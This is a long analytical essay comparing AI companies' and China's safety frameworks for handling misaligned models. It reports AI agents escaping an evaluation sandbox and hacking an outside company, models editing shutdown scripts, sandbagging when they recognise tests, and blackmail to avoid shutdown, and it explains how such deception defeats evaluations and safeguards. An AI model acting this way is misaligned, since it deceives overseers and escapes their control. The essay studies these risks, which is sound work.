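Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. If it could not do so in time, it would pause. Anthropic (2026) later explained that this was a way to plan for risks that did not exist yet. In 2023 language models were mostly chat programs, and nobody knew when one might be able to help someone build a weapon.

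In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for some of its models, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, it developed better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The company says the policy led it to build them, because staff had to treat the safeguards as a condition of launching a model.

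### Why the design suits misuse better

Suppose a company applies an if-then promise to biological weapons. Evaluators ask the model for help with the difficult steps, and experts judge whether its answers would be useful to an attacker. If they would, the company adds safeguards to keep users from getting such answers, then pays people to try to get past them. The likely wrongdoer is outside the company, and the tests measure a capability that the model has no particular reason to hide.

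Misalignment makes each of these steps harder. The threshold measures capability, but misalignment concerns propensity, which is what a model tends to do. If two models are equally good at hacking but only one breaks into servers without being asked, a capability threshold treats them the same. A barrier between the model and its customers does not protect the company's own systems, where the model may already be writing code and running experiments. The safeguards may also come too late if the company chooses them only after testing, since a test can itself be dangerous.

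A misaligned model can also distort its own evaluation. It might deliberately fail at a dangerous task, so that the company concludes it has not reached the threshold. Or it might behave well whenever it believes it is being tested, so that the company concludes the model's goals are harmless. The company could then keep its if-then promise without ever adding the safeguards, because the condition for adding them would never appear to be met.

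Hidden capability is easier to deal with than hidden misalignment, because completing a task proves that a model can do it, whereas no amount of good behaviour proves that a model will keep behaving well. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore strong evidence of misalignment, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment, and it gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company declines to guarantee its standard for misalignment because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also expects that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments, in which case reviewers would have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence.

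A company can avoid much of this difficulty while its models are still weak. If it can show that a model could not commit serious sabotage, or could not do so unnoticed, the model's goals matter less. Anthropic expects early safety arguments to rely heavily on such limits. As models improve, it would add internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. Some of that evidence could come from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings and so relies less on its behavior.

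### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas, OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must stop developing the model until it has worked out what they should be. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

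That version has no separate threshold for misalignment. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which it studies but does not tie to required protections. Once a model crosses one of the three capability thresholds, OpenAI considers safeguards against a misaligned model as well as against malicious users. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, which consists of capability tests and reports on the safeguards, before the company's leaders decide.

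The framework also sensibly covers important agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. But the July agents were taking part in an evaluation, which is the step OpenAI relies on to find out which safeguards a model needs.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also directly addresses the risk that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down, though the company describes its approach as exploratory. When a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before launch, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

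A safety case suits misalignment better than a fixed test because its writers must state their assumptions, so a reviewer can ask which ones depend on the model's honesty. But Google DeepMind promises less than OpenAI about what happens if the case is inadequate, saying only that its response "may" include pausing deployment or development.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, chose a number instead. Its August 2025 risk management framework uses MASK, a public benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. xAI committed to deploying a model only if it lied in less than half of the cases. This is unusual because it is a firm limit on what a model tends to do, and outsiders can run the same benchmark. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and so would one that recognised the questions and was honest only when answering them. The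 limit also applies to deployment, so xAI could continue developing a model that failed.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the policy also required the company to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them.

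By early 2026 that rule was close to taking effect. Anthropic (2026) announced in its policy update log for 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case.

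Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic replaced fixed safeguards for each future level with two kinds of document. In Risk Reports, it assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months and explains why it is going ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safety, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The company moved its stricter standards into recommendations for the whole industry.

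Anthropic gave several reasons. Thresholds had turned out much less clear than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

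One company might also have been unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. RAND says its strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed such protection, but they had moved slowly. The company could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

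Its main argument is that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. As a further reason, Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

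### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Its promises differ in strength:

| Status | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. |
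| Commitment in certain circumstances | Delay development if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Delay if every rival with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. |
| Aim | Reach the goals in its roadmap. Meet the industry-wide recommendations, including a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. |

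Anthropic promises particular safeguards against biological weapons, whereas for misalignment it promises to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the stricter standard but does not guarantee it. The new policy is more open about misalignment than the old one, but its firmest safeguards are still against dangers that come from people.

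The Risk Reports cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They cover other internal models only if the company decides they are significantly riskier than those it has already reported on. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count under the misalignment threshold only if it pointed to sabotage on a catastrophic scale.

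Roadmap goals are easier to check when they concern misuse. Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that could find at least as many ways past its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system's results with those of outsiders between April and September. No such comparison is possible for misalignment, because nobody has a reliable count of the hidden faults that an audit should have found.

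### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning a commitment that it had presented as binding. The company argues that the commitment was always conditional. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

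Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in that version. Some critics reply that the commitments were more than implied. They have a good case because the policy's opening sentence called it a public commitment and the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

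Still, the company did not go ahead with a model that its old policy required it to hold back. It withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause. That is more honest than quietly ignoring the promise, but it would not reassure anyone who had relied on it, because a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is against its interests.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. Using the exception would have encouraged the company to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They prefer the third choice and value the new reports because Anthropic has to explain its decisions about internal models as well as public ones.

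They are also seriously concerned that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that publishes a worrying report and carries on will attract less attention than one that breaks a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They write that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". In their view, it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying the most capable models, and it should be pressing harder for regulation if competition is the problem.

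The argument from competition is also weaker for misalignment than for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, withholding a similar model may prevent little harm, because attackers can use the rival's. But a rival's misaligned model doesn't make Anthropic's safer, and each additional misaligned model adds to the danger. Anthropic can still argue that it needs to stay at the frontier to do useful safety research. That is a reason to keep building models in general, but a poor reason to keep using a particular model after finding evidence that it works against its operators. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise to pause if it found such evidence.

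### Testing a published safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what the company now offers in place of fixed safeguards. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, especially Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic considers whether a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument claim by claim.

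Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, corrupt the training of its successors, copy itself out of the company's systems or undermine decisions within a government. The company then separates misalignment it has already observed from misalignment it may have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, or appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the estimate has roughly this form:

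risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would lead to × chance that safeguards do not prevent the harm

The chance that known misalignment exists is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so the argument about it relies on the other two factors. For severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, the argument relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist.

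Eight claims support these estimates. The right-hand column considers what would happen to each if the model were deceptive:

| Anthropic's claim | If the model is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. | Could fail, because the model might hide this ability in tests. |
| 2. Known misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, since the models seem only to be trying to do their tasks well. | Could fail, because the apparent motive might be false. |
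| 3. Unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, since neither earlier models nor alignment tests have revealed any. | Largely fails, because a good deceiver would produce the same results. |
| 4. Unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is unlikely to do great harm, partly because current models could not carry out a successful attack. | Partly survives, because it relies on limited ability, unless the model has hidden that ability. |
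| 5. Safeguards would probably stop harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4, because a model would probably make several attempts and people would notice at least one. | Could fail, because a deceptive model might not behave so conspicuously. |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from pervasive misalignment. | Becomes weaker still, and Anthropic is not confident of it to begin with. |
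| 7. The eight pathways cover the important dangers. | Mostly survives, because it depends on how well people have thought through the dangers. |
| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk, because it is difficult and few people would want to do it. | Survives for human culprits, but could fail if an earlier AI model did the engineering. |

Much of the argument depends on claim 1. Anthropic often reasons that if its models were seriously misaligned, it would have seen signs of it. This is a good inference if models are bad at hiding such signs, but a misaligned model that hid them well would leave the same clean record as an aligned one.

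Multiplying the factors can also make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model is misaligned, a 1 in 10 chance that this leads it to attempt something catastrophic, and a 1 in 10 chance that the safeguards fail. The overall risk is 1 in 1,000. But if a misaligned model would probably also be a skilled deceiver, the second and third chances might each be 1 in 2, which would raise the overall risk to 1 in 40. The estimates have to allow for the possibility that one hidden ability makes several protections fail together.

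Claim 1 was still reasonable in August 2026, because investigators could follow most of the July agents' written reasoning. Anthropic also supports claim 3 with experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned. These models' bad behaviour was not subtle, which suggests people would notice it in a real model. The company became less confident in this evidence after the Hugging Face attack. It lists among the report's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may recognise tests more often, and may change suddenly as they grow.

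Some of the evidence may also be less reliable than it looks. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, which makes that reasoning worse evidence of its goals. The report also contains Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which could catch mistakes but adds no reassurance about whether Claude is deceptive.

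Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from its models as evidence has accumulated. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company had no plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development broadly. A written argument can take such incidents into account, which a fixed test would not have done, but no particular estimate obliges Anthropic to stop.

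The August report also showed that firm commitments can fail in practice. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Such classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections it had promised to maintain. Outsiders learned of the failure because Anthropic found it and chose to disclose it. They would have a harder time learning that a model was misaligned, because the company might not know either.

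### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

The threshold for automated AI research still leaves a lot of room for judgement. Under version 3.4, AI would cross it by replacing researchers across the company, or by plausibly causing the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

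Anthropic revised the definition in July to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research, with the opportunities for sabotage that this brings, without crossing the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest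 released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall progress.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. Its promises to delay development also apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable when Anthropic concludes that the model itself has crossed the threshold, so a statement about future models does not clearly trigger these duties.

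Anthropic has voluntarily invited outside reviewers, on varying terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. METR's evaluators saw far more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers cannot fully check them.

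### Changes after July 2026

Anthropic slowed down in November although none of its commitments clearly required it to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

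Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. This addresses misalignment directly, since a misaligned model could affect how Anthropic trains the next one and the evidence it uses to judge whether that model is safe. Two weeks is a short time to detect misalignment. OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company, and subtle sabotage would be harder to spot. Amodei himself had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

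These decisions support Anthropic's claim that it can act cautiously without a rule that forces it to, but the company can freely reverse them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and employee-like access for evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not specify what evidence would convince the company.

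Since July, OpenAI has mostly changed its containment and reporting. It stopped using the prototype, added security measures for training and evaluation, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. These measures protect the testing stage, which the Preparedness Framework had treated mainly as a way to measure danger. They do not set a level of misalignment at which OpenAI would have to stop developing a model.

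## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China has published a version of its national framework on AI risks and safeguards every September since 2024. The first version warned that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. The third, published two months after the attack on Hugging Face, describes models that deceive their evaluators and disable shutdown scripts. But the framework is voluntary, and China's binding AI rules mostly concern content and data.

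### Three versions in three years

The framework comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, Version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026.

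No version of the framework is legally binding. In a state television interview, republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. A company that ignores it may therefore find it harder to satisfy its regulator.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the framework to NIST's but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. China also revises its framework faster. Version 3.0 already covers behaviour like that of the July agents, while NIST's main framework still dates from 2023.

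### Where the drafters put loss of control

In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 divided AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as bias, false output and poisoned training data. Application risks come from how the technology is used, for example in cyberattacks, crime or propaganda.

TC260 listed "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last among the application risks, in a group headed "ethical". It warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". Calling this an application risk is odd, because a system could pursue a goal of its own even if nobody misapplied it. TC260 did count foreign export restrictions on chips as an inherent risk.

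A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk to technical measures. The only measure it lists for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors, such as government, critical infrastructure and public safety, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". This might not cover an AI company's research servers, where a system could begin to escape control. The framework also does not explain how emergency controls would work on a system that interfered with them. A general measure for all application risks is more promising. It would require the authorities to register systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, whatever their purpose.

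Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. It moved loss of control into this class, which also includes unemployment and electricity use. The drafters still treated loss of control as a future risk. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that they wrote that sudden leaps in intelligence could create risks of AI "vying with humanity for control".

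In version 3.0, TC260 treats misbehaviour as a present problem. It keeps escape from human control among the derivative risks but adds "behaviour departing from expectations" to the inherent ones. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse users' instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working or underperformed when they recognised an evaluation. It also mentions models that escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. That description closely matches the July attack, though TC260 does not name OpenAI.

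A third entry, listed under application risks, describes agents that form an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. The entry captures misalignment well because the scenario requires neither a malicious user nor a self-aware machine.

### What "controllable" means

TC260's guiding principles for version 3.0 include ensuring that AI is "safe and controllable", but the phrase does not specify who should control what. Chinese policy uses "controllable" and related words in at least three senses.

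The first is control by the user. Version 1.0 tells organisations in sensitive sectors to supervise their AI systems, avoid relying on them completely and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

The second is control by the state. It covers both content, which TC260 links to "ideological security", and suppliers. In Chinese technology policy, "independent and controllable" usually describes technology that a foreign government cannot cut off. TC260 raises the same concern when it objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of chips and software.

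The third is human control over an autonomous system, which is the sense that matters for misalignment. The following passages, some translated from Chinese, show how the meaning shifts:

| Subject | Wording | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| AI in sensitive sectors (1.0) | "remain subject to human control" | An organisation controls the system it uses |
| Accidents in finance, energy or transport (1.0) | "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" | Operators control a machine that people can misuse or break |
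| Weapons (2.0) | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" | States control who can learn to make weapons |
| Trials of new technology (3.0) | a "controllable" regulatory sandbox | Regulators control companies' experiments |
| Models that resist shutdown or deceive evaluators (3.0) | "operational controllability" and "interruptibility" | People control an autonomous system |

A misaligned model could be controllable in the second sense. For example, it might refuse every politically sensitive question and run entirely on Chinese chips, yet still break out of a test environment. Content rules can also conflict with user control, since a model that refuses a question on the state's behalf is not doing what the user wants.

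The second and third senses overlap in one respect. Sheehan and Singer write that Chinese leaders fear AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A government that wants to control the information its citizens see has a strong reason to worry about AI systems that nobody controls.

### Would the safeguards work against a resisting system?

Version 3.0 clearly treats the AI system itself as a possible source of threats, which addresses the first of the five questions. Its safeguards are harder to assess because many would work only if companies built them outside the model.

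Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 calls for human control systems at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations" it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker that cuts a server's power or network connection works without the model's cooperation, as long as no copy is running elsewhere. A button that runs a shutdown script may fail if the model can edit the script, which version 3.0 describes models doing.

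In version 3.0, TC260 links autonomous cyberattacks to weak limits on a model's behaviour, poor sandboxing and inadequate real-time monitoring. This fits the July attack well, since OpenAI's sandboxing and monitoring both fell short. The section on agents' own security risks is more conventional. It covers stolen credentials, tampered tools and corrupted memories, and attributes agents' departures from their tasks to limited planning ability, changed conditions or outside interference. A company that planned only for those risks would be better prepared for a hijacked agent than for a misaligned one.

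Version 1.0's testing provisions have much the same weakness as the EU's high-risk rules. Developers define their objectives in advance, then test with varied data and sandbox simulations, which a system might learn to recognise. Version 3.0 acknowledges that deceptive behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a response that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Evaluators would also keep changing the tests' content and scenarios.

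Changing the tests makes them harder to memorise, but a model could still behave well whenever it recognised that it was being tested. Spot checks would be more useful if regulators examined what a system had done in ordinary use. Chinese testing also has gaps in more familiar areas. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said in the same report that there was an urgent need to develop regular tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A state-led benchmark announced in July addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

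The framework's guidance applies well before release, and even version 1.0 asks developers to secure their model training environments. However, the grading system could understate the danger of a prototype. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that version 2.0 has five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, and that version 3.0 keeps the same three main grading factors: where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. An internal prototype may be highly intelligent but have few users and no role in a sensitive industry, so two of the three factors could point to a low grade.

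To deal with the aftermath of a loss of control, TC260 recommended emergency plans and drills in version 1.0, and asked service providers to report safety incidents promptly to the authorities. Drills are useful, and many other frameworks lack them, but they would be more useful if staff practised stopping a system that had copied itself or disabled the usual controls, which the drafters did not ask for. Version 3.0 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Such a system could require someone to contain a runaway model, but a voluntary framework cannot impose that duty itself.

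### The binding rules beside the framework

China's main rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", prevent illegal content and protect personal data. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

A provider could comply with all these rules without showing that it can stop a model that resists. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company testing a prototype like OpenAI's would therefore be exempt, although ordinary cybersecurity law could still apply to a break-in.

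Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They do not expect this to change, even though the framework now covers much more. The first standards developed from the framework also focus on content. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it. By October, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force, which help people recognise deepfakes but do not stop an agent from hacking a server.

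In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued policy guidance on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right, after years of concentrating on generative AI, model filing, content moderation and data. The guidance also promotes the development of agents, which may conflict with the aim of governing them.

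The loss-of-control language therefore creates no direct duty, but it may affect companies indirectly. TC260 could turn its entry on deceptive models into a standard, which a regulator could then require companies to meet. This can happen quickly when officials want it to, as it did with the labelling standards. Until then, a regulator can do as Wen suggests and use the framework to ask why a company has not prepared for behaviour that a national committee has publicly described.

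### What the United States and China put in writing

Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control" when he visited Washington in September 2026, while Donald Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) record agreements between the United States and China to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua, however, still wrote "artificial intelligence".

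The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His interview is weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the written record of the September agreements.

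The agreement Bessent described limits what commanders may delegate to a machine, but it would leave much of the problem unsolved even if both countries kept to it. An officer can be involved in every decision and still approve a bad one if the system that selected the target or summarised the intelligence has misled them. "Involved" is also a low standard, since it does not require that the officer have the time or information to disagree.

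### Shared concern or declaration?

One reason to think China's concern about AI safety is genuine is that its officials have raised the subject consistently. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces China's willingness to engage on global AI governance back to at least 2017 and quotes Xi at an international AI conference in July 2026: "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in presenting China as a willing partner, but the statements it quotes are public.

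Xi also called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, TC260, the committee that writes China's technical standards, used almost the same list in version 3.0. This shows that the committee quickly picks up the leadership's language, though committees may also repeat a leader's words out of deference.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They note that China released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week and used the following week's United Nations meetings to promote a different initiative. If they are right, the framework's warnings are unlikely to be meant only for foreign readers.

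Sceptics can point to China's binding rules and its priorities. Sheehan and Singer themselves describe Beijing's earlier talk of safety as "predominantly symbolic rhetoric" and judge that it puts development ahead of risk. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the state-linked research institute CAICT has ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" because it considers the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Sceptics can also point to the United States. Trump rejected global AI regulation in the week of the Shenzhen talks, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither country has explained how their understanding on military AI would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

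The Chinese concern is probably sincere, because the committee described models editing their own shutdown scripts, a detail it would not have needed for a mere slogan. But neither the framework nor the summits have yet required developers to do anything about such models. The incident channel is the most practical result so far, and its value depends on what each government learns from its own companies. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack to them, so a government relying on such reports might have had nothing to pass on.

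## AI as Normal Technology: an open defence of treating AI as a tool

Most governance frameworks that treat AI as a tool never argue for doing so. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the argument openly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and maintain that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They consider electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. The essay has no legal force, but it advises policymakers and gives reasons that can be checked against later events. After the attack on Hugging Face, they did some of this checking themselves. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor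 and Narayanan, 2026), published in September, they defend most of the argument but admit several mistakes.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to modify its environment. A program may be capable of transferring money, but it can't do so without access to a bank account. They expect AI capabilities to grow indefinitely and accept that people could lose control if highly capable systems also gained a lot of power. They think limiting that power is more realistic than concentrating on alignment. Those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, often concentrate on alignment because they doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system.

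The July attack complicates this distinction, because OpenAI's agents had little power in their sandboxes and used their hacking skills to get more. Kapoor and Narayanan now single out cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously. They want separate defences against other specific dangers, such as biological weapons and military AI. It is reasonable not to generalise from hacking to every danger, since some require physical facilities, such as laboratories, that an agent cannot download. But hacking is a large exception to the distinction because so much of the economy runs on networked computers.

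Limiting a system's power also depends on the people who control its access. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But a system may not need to be that persuasive to influence the people who control its access. In an Anthropic experiment, a model tried to prevent its own shutdown through blackmail, which required only someone's personal information.

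### Slow adoption as a safeguard

The second step in the argument is that society takes decades to adopt a major technology, even if inventors progress quickly. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to benefit from them. AI faces similar delays, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most organisations in fields such as criminal risk prediction still used decades-old statistical methods. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply, quotes this passage but disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

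Slow adoption is important for safety because it gives organisations time to test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

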